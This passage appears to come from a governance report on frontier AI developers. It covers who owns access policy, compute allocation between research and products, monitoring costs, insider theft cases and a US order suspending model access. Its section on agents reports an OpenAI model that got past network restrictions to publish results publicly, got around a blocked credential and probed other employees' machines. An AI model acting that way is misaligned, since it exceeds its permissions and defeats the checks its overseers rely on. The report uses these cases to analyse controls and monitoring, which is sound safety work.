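- **Access policy:** nobody is named as owning the rules on which sensitive resources a model may reach, or as deciding when to widen its access.
- **Catastrophic risk:** nobody is named as assessing the danger from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires.
- **Pausing:** the missing authority to pause or restrict a model, mentioned earlier, extends to moving its work to a weaker but more trusted one.
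- **Incident reports:** nobody is named as reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which SB 53 requires within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

The second main finding is that the sources describe what the generic developer's automated controls do, but not who writes the rules they enforce. These controls manage access, restrict an agent's commands, test changes to security-related code and confine agents to sandboxes. A sandbox can work perfectly and still let an agent reach the internet if someone has added the wrong address to its list of permitted sites.

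Carlucci and colleagues used another technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to show how such rules could weaken without any single failure. Staff might grant a few permission exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the amount of AI-written code grows. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the same pressure for speed drives them all, so sandboxes, monitoring and review weaken together. Reviewers are unlikely to notice because they examine one code change at a time and nobody is assigned to look at the combined effect.

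The third finding is that nobody is named to narrow a model's use. In the generic developer, an executive safety officer may authorise temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no matching power to reduce use. This finding is weaker than the other two, because another row of the generic developer model lets the same officer "authorise or restrict" deployment scope. Only a named power to pull back a model already in use seems to be missing, and the row on pausing covers that, so the third finding adds little to the first.

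### The gaps compared with what OpenAI and Anthropic publish

A generic developer made from several companies' documents can have gaps that a real company has filled. Carlucci and colleagues also worked from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and did not cite OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The current documents fill some of the four empty rows, at least in part.

| Row with no controller | OpenAI's frameworks | Anthropic's policy |
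|---|---|---|
| Owning the access policy | Authorised staff only, with regular review of access controls; no owner named | No owner named |
| Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | The Safety Advisory Group assesses significant internal agents and leadership decides; nobody named for the quarterly summaries | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve Risk Reports that cover riskier internal models; nobody named for the quarterly summaries |
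| Pausing or restricting a model in use | The chief executive or designee decides on deployment and the board may reverse it; nobody named for an emergency | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide on deployment plans; nobody named for an emergency |
| Reporting incidents to the regulator | OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance; no post named | Left to separate legal documents |

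The gap on assessing risk is therefore smaller than the study suggests, since both companies name who judges it for at least some internal models. Both still have a gap on access policy, which is more worrying in daily work because staff decide about access far more often than about releases.

A chief executive who makes every final decision on deployment can presumably pause or withdraw a model. But neither company states in its framework who may do so when that executive can't be reached. OpenAI states that its incident response teams act to contain incidents, but not whether they may stop a model that another team is using.

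Carlucci and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method, not as claims about any company, and their caveat about undisclosed owners applies to all four empty rows. Deciding what counts as a controller takes judgement, so other analysts could arrive at a different set of rows. Carlucci's team used a language model to help sort the source material and check their findings, and reviewed its output by hand. The generic developer combines a review delay taken from OpenAI with a safety officer who resembles Anthropic's, so no real company is likely to match it.

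Missing names are therefore better evidence of what a company discloses than of how it operates. A company may have good reasons to omit them, since attackers would like to know which employees can grant access to the weights, and the framework would need revising whenever a named person left. Carlucci and colleagues accept a similar concern about detailed operating figures, which they would give in full only to a designated auditor. But these concerns hardly apply to job titles. Anthropic already describes the responsible scaling officer's duties without naming the officer, and a developer could likewise disclose that the engineer on duty may pause any training run.

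## Who allocates computing power

The frameworks don't cover who allocates processors, so the main evidence comes from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, interviews with OpenAI executives, and researchers who left OpenAI after losing arguments over compute.

A developer allocates compute at four levels, and each decision limits the ones below it. The table shows who usually makes each decision, though this varies by company.

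| Level | Decision | Usual decider | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How many processors to buy or lease | Chief executive and board, advised by finance and infrastructure | Years |
| Split | How much compute serves customers and how much goes to research | Chief executive, with the heads of product and research | Months |
| Group shares | How much each research team gets | Head of research or chief scientist | About a quarter |
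| Scheduling | Which job runs now | Software, under rules that infrastructure staff maintain | Minutes to days |

### Buying capacity

By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A research head who wants more processors this month therefore usually has to take them from another team. Contracts this large normally need the board's approval, so directors probably have more influence over compute when it is bought than at any later stage.

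In March, Altman took charge of building OpenAI's data centres, but the staff who plan and run the capacity answer to Brockman. Sachin Katti, the head of infrastructure and compute, set 15 November 2026 as his last day. His successor, Uday Ruddarraju, reports directly to Brockman, according to India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*. Their organisation plans OpenAI's infrastructure and supports training and running its models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti leaves role and will become adviser*, which cites CNBC. Brockman also runs the product business, so he oversees both the supply of compute and the products that compete with research for it.

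Google and Meta own many of the data centres they use, and Google also has to divide its computing power between its own models and its customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion. Google cannot train its own models on processors while it is renting them to Anthropic. Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind are separate divisions, so the choice falls to executives above both, and ultimately to the chief executive of the parent company, Alphabet. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls a majority of shareholder votes, so a large purchase could hardly go ahead without his approval. These are inferences from company structure, and they don't show who divides the processors once they arrive.

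### Serving customers or training the next model

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that at most 27% of this went on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. A year earlier, at most 44% went on serving customers. Part of the fall may be because serving became cheaper, and spending is only a rough guide to processor time.

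Anthropic states that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. It could presumably have sold more by training less, so someone at Anthropic was keeping compute for research instead of selling it. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but does not disclose how it decides the split between research and customers. A shared pool makes that decision more important, because the people who control the pool can move processors from one use to the other without signing a new contract.

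OpenAI's executives describe the same shortage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports that Brockman complained in a company video, around the start of 2026, that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to invest in research. By April OpenAI had given up video generation. In an interview that month, published as Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said the company would not have enough compute for even its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

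Chen, the chief research officer, said in February that long-term, foundational research accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment. This is compatible with Brockman's complaint, since research can get most of the compute and still not have enough. Brockman manages products and Chen manages research, so the reporting lines suggest that Altman decides how compute is split between them.

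### Dividing the research share

OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article in The Irish Times. The article is based partly on accounts from ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often had requests refused, or received too little computing power to test their ideas. The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected.

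Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it learned before. People close to him said that leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing type of model was more promising. Tworek left the company in January 2026.

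This is good evidence that the chief scientist has a large say in who gets compute, but much weaker evidence that he has chosen badly, because his job is to choose between promising ideas and most have to be turned down. Chen rejected the suggestion that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research and pointed to hundreds of projects that began with researchers rather than managers. Chen and the critics may both be right if most of the long-term research concerns language models. A researcher outside that field could then get almost no compute even though the total for research seemed large.

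### Quotas, priority and preemption

A team that wins a share of computing power still has to go through the scheduler, the program that assigns processors to waiting jobs. Staff submit a job and specify how many processors it needs. The scheduler starts the job when enough processors are free and the company's rules allow it.

A quota limits how many processors a team may use at once, or how many hours of processor time it may use in a given period. In many systems a quota is only a ceiling and doesn't reserve processors for the team, though staff often talk as if it did. A job's priority is its rank in the queue. Preemption means stopping a running job to make room for a more important one and returning the stopped job to the queue.

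Preemption means a company doesn't have to leave processors idle in case something urgent comes up. A small team can borrow idle processors beyond its quota, since the scheduler can take them back at once. Preemption could also help a safety team that urgently needs to test a model.

Large training jobs are affected most when too few processors are available. They spread one model over many processors that exchange results at every step, so a job designed for 1,000 processors generally cannot run on 900.

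The following example uses invented figures. An alignment team has a quota of 1,000 processors on a cluster of 10,000. It wants to run one job on all 1,000 for a week (168 hours). Product teams are preparing a launch, and their jobs have higher priority.

1. Launch jobs take over the team's processors five times that week, for 90 hours in total. This leaves 78 hours.
2. For another 20 hours only 700 of the processors are free, so the job has to wait. This leaves 58 hours.
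3. The job saves a copy of its work every six hours. Each removal therefore destroys three hours of work on average, or 15 hours over the five removals. This leaves 43 hours.
4. Each of the five restarts takes an hour. The team ends the week with 38 hours of useful work.

The team's quota is still 10% of the cluster's time, but the team has received only 2.3%, or 23% of what the quota seemed to promise. An executive who checks the budget sees 10%, and one who checks the scheduler's log sees that the job ran for 58 hours, or 35% of the week. Only the team is likely to know that 20 of those hours were lost to repeated work and restarts.

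The person who ranked the launch jobs above the alignment job therefore affected the team's week more than the person who set its quota. The ranking may have come from a senior executive, or from an engineer who picked "urgent" from a menu. A company can protect a team by reserving some processors where other jobs cannot preempt the team's own, or by limiting how many hours a week it can lose. Reserved processors will sometimes stand idle, which is hard to defend when every other team is short of computing power. Developers seldom publish their scheduling rules, so outsiders cannot tell how common such losses are.

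Priority can also favour safety work. In August 2026, while many jobs were waiting for more secure environments, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into them first. During those weeks, being at the front of that queue probably helped a team more than a larger quota would have.

### The 2023 pledge to superalignment

OpenAI's superalignment team failed to get its compute at the budget stage, before any scheduler was involved. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, naming Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as its leaders. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the team's effort. Later in the announcement, it described the same 20% as going to the problem of superintelligence alignment over four years. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

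This wording leaves open how much compute the team should have had in any one year. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 blocks of processors by July 2023 and that its total then doubled every year. If the team got 20 blocks in each of the four years, its share of OpenAI's compute would be 20%, 10%, 5% and then 2.5%. If the pledge meant 5 blocks a year, for a total of 20, the share would start at 5% and end at about 0.6%. On either reading the share shrinks fast because the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured, though many people understood it as a promise of a fifth of the company's computing power.

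*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to spread the compute over four years. OpenAI could have intended to provide 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

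They also said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and that researchers could ask for "flex" compute for new projects between those reviews. By their account, leadership routinely turned down the superalignment team's flex requests, even though OpenAI's chief scientist was one of the team's leaders. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

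Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to dismiss Altman, whom the company soon reinstated. Another said the trouble had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue successfully for its compute. If they are right, the pledge depended heavily on one person's influence. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

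OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but later in 2024 it wrote to US senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, rather than one team, and that it was still upholding that commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement's opening paragraph ties the compute closely to the new team, and the refusals are hard to reconcile with calling that team the main bet. OpenAI can also argue that the four years run until July 2027. To check whether OpenAI has kept the promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and what it counts as safety work.

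Newer claims have the same problem. In September 2026 Brockman said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors and put a great deal of compute into safety and alignment (卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*). He did not say what share of OpenAI's compute this was. Even when such statements are true, outsiders learn little from them about whether a safety team can get processors when a research executive would rather use them elsewhere.

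### Who pays for monitoring

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. This estimate is more useful because it gives a baseline for the percentage. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for RL training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

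eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the cost as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high. If monitored inference took up 30% of a cluster, an invented figure, the monitoring would need another 6%. OpenAI also says that the cost varies substantially between workloads, so 20% may be a poor guide to any single run.

According to eWeek, a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers. If a cluster is full, the processors must still be taken from another job, and OpenAI's August post does not assign the cost to any team's budget.

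If the compute for monitoring comes out of the monitored team's allocation, a team using all of its 1,000 processors for monitored inference has about 833 left for its own work. That gives it a reason to drop wasteful experiments, but also a reason to argue that its work needs no monitoring. If the compute comes out of the safety team's allocation, a research group that doubles its run also doubles the amount the safety team must provide, perhaps without asking. The company could instead set the compute aside before dividing the rest, but then teams doing low-risk work give up compute to monitor other teams' risky runs. Taking it from the monitored team seems best, provided that someone outside the team decides what needs monitoring.

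How OpenAI classifies monitoring also affects its 2023 pledge. OpenAI says the pledge covers safety work across the company, and monitoring is arguably safety work. OpenAI's compute has grown a lot since July 2023, so monitoring alone might account for much of the promised amount. OpenAI could then meet the pledge without giving any more processors to researchers who study how to control future models.

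### What cloud providers and data-centre owners control

Frontier developers often run their models on machines that belong to someone else. The owner of a data centre controls the building, electricity and cooling, and a cloud provider usually owns the processors too. The owner decides who has physical access to the machines and could stop every job in a hall by cutting the power. Cloud contracts normally also let the provider suspend a customer that fails to pay or breaks the terms of use.

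The developer usually keeps control of which jobs run, in what order and for which team. Anthropic has built its own software layer to distribute work across processors from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, although moving a large training run to a different kind of chip can take considerable engineering.

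A developer can also control the design of a data center it does not own. In OpenAI's arrangement with SB Energy, a SoftBank company, SoftBank builds and owns the project. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI decides how to group and connect the processors and designs the cooling, racks and power systems. Those choices come years before a training run is submitted and affect how large a single run can be.

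A compute supplier has the most influence before it delivers the machines, when it can still keep the capacity or sell it to someone else. Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic, also sell it compute, resell its Claude models and compete with it, as does Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) cites reports, based on a leaked version of the IPO filing, that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity because these companies increasingly saw it as a competitor. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, has also agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, using its own processors.

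Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. Outside partners provide the site and power and run the data centre day to day, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Anthropic would still rely on other companies for data centres, but they would be less likely to want the same processors for a competing model.

Contracts also bind the developer. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although Sean notes that it pays only as the providers deliver. A research chief who leaves part of a cluster idle while engineers repair its isolation therefore saves almost nothing on the rent. The executives who decide whether the repair is finished also face immediate pressure to run another job on those processors.

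## Who grants access to models, code and clusters

Because permissions, unlike processors, are not scarce, a company can let a hundred people read the same code without taking anything from anyone. Access therefore tends to spread until someone deliberately cuts it back. Most access decisions are small, and software often makes them by applying rules someone wrote earlier.

### One request from start to finish

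OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes in unusual detail how a frontier developer handles access requests. The description is out of date because OpenAI restructured its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, but it covers most of the parts that any system for granting access needs.

Suppose a researcher wants to read the storage that holds a saved copy of an unreleased model, for a two-week experiment. Her request would go through these steps, the last of which comes from OpenAI's 2026 framework:

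1. **Identity check.** She logs in through a Microsoft identity service, which checks more strictly when a login looks risky.
2. **Role.** A role is a bundle of permissions for one kind of work. She searches for the storage in AccessManager, OpenAI's internal permissions tool, and a language model suggests a suitable role. OpenAI added these suggestions so that staff would stop relying on broad, generic roles.
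3. **Approval.** AccessManager sends the request to the approvers listed in the policy for that storage. Because the storage holds weights, more than one person must agree.
4. **Expiry.** Her access lapses after a set period unless she renews it.
5. **Log.** The system keeps records so that someone can later check who had access. OpenAI also runs detection tools, whose details it withholds.
6. **Periodic review.** Someone checks from time to time whether the access rules still make sense.

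The best current source is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers security in two pages. Access to unreleased weights still requires multi-party approval. For staff who use an unreleased model without handling its weights, OpenAI limits how fast they can send requests, but it says only that it "may" log when it grants this kind of access. It also doesn't say how often the reviews take place, who conducts them or who approves access.

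OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, online in June 2026, places AccessManager with an identity team in the security department. The table combines this with the older description. OpenAI has not published a list of who can override each step, so most of the last column is inferred from how the system works.

| Step | Who owns it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
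| Identity check | The identity team | Probably the identity service's administrators |
| Role | The identity team runs the tool; OpenAI does not say who defines the roles | Whoever can change what a role includes |
| Approval | The approvers listed in the policy | Whoever can rewrite the policy or use emergency access |
| Expiry | Whoever writes the policy | The approvers, by renewing the access |
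| Log | Not disclosed, probably security | Ideally nobody |
| Periodic review | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Whoever writes the access policy has more power over access than any single approver, because the policy determines who the approvers are, how many must agree and how long access lasts. Carlucci and colleagues found that nobody owned this policy in their generic developer. At OpenAI, the identity team sets the strategy for the permissions system, but the team that owns a model or dataset may well write the rules for access to it.

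Emergency access is the other way to bypass the approvers. Engineers call it "break-glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm, and use it when waiting for approval would do more harm than skipping it. The new manager's tasks include making such access an exception and replacing "broad standing privilege" with permissions that depend on risk. The company will also judge the manager on reducing friction for legitimate work. That is reasonable, since staff who wait days for routine access look for ways around the system, but it also gives the team that controls access a reason to grant it quickly.

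OpenAI has not said whether an executive can order access for someone the approvers have refused. Even an executive who can't could press for a different policy or different approvers. The identity team's place in the security department suggests that it reports to Stuckey. If so, the executives above it are Stuckey and probably Brockman.

### What a second approver adds

Suppose an attacker has taken over a researcher's account and uses it to request access to the weights. If each approver wrongly agrees with probability q, requiring two approvers who judge independently, instead of one, lowers the attacker's chance of success from q to q². If q is 5%, the chance falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 400.

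Approvers often influence each other, though. If they share a manager who has told them both that a project is urgent, whatever makes one of them careless will probably affect the other. Let s be the share of cases in which the second approver simply follows the first. The attacker's chance is then

q·[s + (1 − s)·q]

Habit raises q because an approver who sees forty requests a day, nearly all legitimate, learns that approving is almost always right and stops reading closely. The figures below are invented to illustrate the size of each effect.

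| How the approvers work | Chance with one approver | Chance with two |
|---|---|---|
| They read carefully and judge separately | 5% | 0.25% |
| They read carefully, but the second follows the first half the time | 5% | 2.6% |
| They approve by habit, but separately | 40% | 16% |
| They approve by habit, and the second follows the first half the time | 40% | 28% |

In the second row, the extra approver only halves the attacker's chance. Making that approver independent would reduce it by another factor of ten. A company can do this by choosing approvers with different managers, hiding the first answer from the second approver, and sending both fewer requests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar practice called "separation of duties", which divides sensitive work among several people and teams so that none can alone do something with broad effects. OpenAI does not disclose how many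 people must approve access to weights or whether they come from different teams.

An attacker can also try again after a refusal. If the approvers judge each request separately and nobody notices the refusals, the probability that at least one of 20 requests succeeds is 64% with one careful approver and 5% with two independent ones. So someone needs to see the refused requests as well as the granted ones.

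Requiring two people to approve access does not protect against someone who can change the list of approvers. OpenAI's 2024 system partly addressed this risk by requiring multi-party approval for changes to the code that configures its infrastructure. OpenAI does not say whether that code included access policies.

### OpenAI's shared code

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for an investigation carried by NDTV. Anyone who could read the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Staff began warning about this several years ago.

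An access request can be handled correctly at every step and still give someone too much access. An engineer proves her identity and requests the role that engineers need, and an approver rightly grants it. If the approver can grant access only to the whole repository, the engineer can then read far more than her task requires.

OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all its code, nor the weights or other critical details of its models. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts can be true if most of the code is in the shared repository and the most sensitive part is elsewhere. It remains unclear how much a rival could learn from the code that hundreds of engineers still share.

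Broad access also makes each stolen account more valuable. When many employees can read a repository, an attacker needs to compromise only the least careful of them. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. Frenkel and colleagues also spoke to independent researchers who had found other weaknesses that would have exposed internal code. Those researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

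Shared code lets engineers reuse one another's work and fix a fault everywhere at once. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly because it attracts staff and helps them come up with ideas.

Anthropic has had a similar problem with shared conversations. In October, the security startup Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records, so the two accounts differ on how serious the breach was. In a post of 3 November, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, OpenAI then invited Cathedral's researchers to attack OpenAI's defences.

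### Insiders who already have permission

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how little an approver can do to prevent misuse by someone who needs access for his job. Google hired Ding in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains AI models. Prosecutors said he copied files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 until May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. According to the first indictment, as described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Google found out about some of the uploads only in December 2023, about a year and a half after the copying began.

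A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found that the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

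The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing in October.

After the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said Ding had "abused his privileged access" (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). An approver would have been right to give a data-centre engineer information about data centres, and a reviewer a year later would probably have concluded that he still needed it. Monitoring what he did with the files had the best chance of catching him, for example through an alert when hundreds of confidential documents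 went to a personal account. Google evidently had some way to detect this by late 2023, but too late to prevent the theft.

Ding took designs for chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, so even the strictest rules on model weights would not have stopped him. Prosecutors also alleged that he had someone else scan his badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be in the office, which was possible because a log can record only which badge or account someone used.

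The second case is still before the courts. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. They allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, where employees found it on 30 September.

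A judge refused bail to Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, on 19 October. The complaint does not accuse him of spying, although prosecutors said more serious charges might follow, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. He had not yet said whether he would plead guilty, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, and the law presumes him innocent.

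OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, its strongest controls may have worked while he sought the same secrets in a room where executives discussed them. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that, according to the complaint, he had no authority to enter that room. A photograph in the complaint allegedly shows him going in on 5 October, so the company evidently had no lock to enforce its rule against his entry.

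By then employees had known about the device for five days. OpenAI reportedly dismissed him on the day of his arrest, and said it had coordinated the timing with federal investigators to avoid interfering with the case. The company may not have suspected him before 5 October, or may have agreed to let him carry on while the FBI gathered evidence. Removing a person's access is normally a security team's simplest step, but during a criminal investigation the team may have to consult others first.

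Permission to read information is also separate from permission to share it. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it dismissed around the same time had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to Infobae's *OpenAI confirma la salida de tres trabajadores* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential data with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account, and OpenAI has not said what the information was.

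ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI itself agreed to give four outside evaluators access to unreleased models, source code and training data. So the company accepts that outsiders sometimes need to see such material, but it wants to choose them itself. People outside the company don't know what the three researchers shared, so they can't say how similar the two disclosures were.

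### When the government withdraws access

The approvers and policies described so far all belong to the developer. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick overrode the company's access decisions. His letter directed Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security institute RUSI, quotes the letter. The government cited national security and a flaw that it believed adversaries might use to get round Fable 5's safeguards.

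Anthropic suspended access for all its customers, including Americans, because it could not easily comply with a narrower suspension. The difficulty probably arose at the first step of an access request, since Anthropic is unlikely to know the nationality of every person who uses a business customer's account. It would know which of its own staff were foreign nationals, because employers in the United States must check that each employee has the right to work there.

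The order was easier to apply to staff but potentially more disruptive. The people who train, test and monitor a model need access to it, and some of those at Anthropic were presumably foreign nationals. If one of them was the only engineer on duty who could shut the model down, the order, which was meant to improve security, would have left nobody on that shift able to do so. RUSI does not describe how Anthropic dealt with this. A developer could prepare for such an order by scheduling at least one person on every shift who would keep their access.

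US export rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, but they generally exempt permanent residents. The quoted part of the letter contains no such exemption. Ding and Alfozan were both permanent residents, but two cases, one of them untried, are weak support for excluding every foreign researcher, and the government did not give insider theft as its reason. Unlike a rule based on nationality, checking how each person uses their access would also cover American citizens.

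Anthropic could have gone to court, as it had when the government labeled it a supply-chain risk, but a lawsuit takes far longer than an order to suspend access. Tension eased after a G7 meeting later that month, when President Trump said the company was no longer a security threat. Anthropic and the White House were then working on a way to assess how serious a flaw in a model is. RUSI warns that without a shared standard for access, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. The Commerce Department could presumably send a similar letter to any other American developer.

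### Agents that hold permissions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a company's internal search. It needs permissions to use these tools, and the easiest way to provide them is to let it act under the account of the employee who started it. The agent can then access whatever the employee can, and the log may record its actions as the employee's.

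OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that can work for hours or days without help. In one test, the model was told to post its results only in the company's Slack. Instead, it followed the benchmark's own rules, got past the restrictions on its network access and published the results on a public website. A person at OpenAI would normally decide whether to release research results, but nobody did in this case.

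In another case, the model got around a control that had blocked it from using a credential. OpenAI concluded that approving single actions is not enough for such models, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Human approvers face the same problem, since an employee who gets twelve approval requests from her agent over two days is unlikely to remember the first when she reads the last.

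OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it for a limited group after adding a monitor that follows each task from start to finish. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, but the user, who wants the task finished, decides whether to continue. That may be acceptable when the agent can reach only the user's own files, but for anything more sensitive, the calculation about approvers supports asking a second person outside the team.

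OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model, which could go anywhere its owner could, used that access to look around other machines without good reason, then tried and failed to reach machines belonging to other employees.

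The June job advertisement describes a better arrangement, in which each agent would have its own permissions, delegated by a person and limited to particular actions and times. Agents and people would not share credentials, and the log would show which agent took each action. The new manager would be expected to "establish" this arrangement, so OpenAI probably did not have it fully in place in June.

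Separate credentials would also make it easier to decide who is responsible for an agent's behaviour. When an agent and its owner share an account, investigators may struggle to tell whether the fault lay in the instructions or in the model. The employee who started the agent can fairly be held responsible for the task she set and the permissions she passed on, but not for the model's tendency to work around restrictions, which she had no means to test. Whoever approved the model for internal use is responsible for that, and for significant agents at OpenAI this means the leadership. In November OpenAI added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

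Permission to use a powerful model can itself be dangerous. Researchers often test versions without the restrictions that a developer adds before release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that an insider could use such a version to mount a large cyberattack or help steal the model's weights. A company that requires two people to approve access to the weights but lets a whole department use the unrestricted model has left a gap in its rules. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Agents also have a large role at Anthropic, which says that Claude writes more than 80% of its code.

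Agents can also do more with a given permission than a person can. A company that lets all its engineers read its internal documents relies partly on nobody having time to read them all. Suppose there are 200,000 documents, a person can read 100 a day, and an agent can read 1,000 a minute. The person would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, while the agent would need less than three and a half hours. Reuters made the same point in its reporting on OpenAI's shared repository. The code's density and complexity may have deterred some attackers in the past, but agents can now sift through it.

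In a small example of this, prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, calendars, where executives worked, and meetings with Saudi officials. Any employee may have been able to look up much of this, and each item might seem harmless alone, but someone could use them together to work out where and when to record a conversation. A system that checks only whether an employee may open each document will not detect what the answers reveal in combination.

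A developer can respond by narrowing what each employee may read, but this slows down the many engineers who have good reasons to look at each other's work. It could instead leave human access as it is and give agents less, so that an agent fixing a fault in one program can read only that program and the ones connected to it. This would make agents less useful, since they help partly by finding things their users didn't know existed. Limiting how many documents an agent may open in an hour, with an alert when it reaches the limit, would interfere less with ordinary work. OpenAI already limits the rate at which staff can use unreleased models, and could do the same for internal search.

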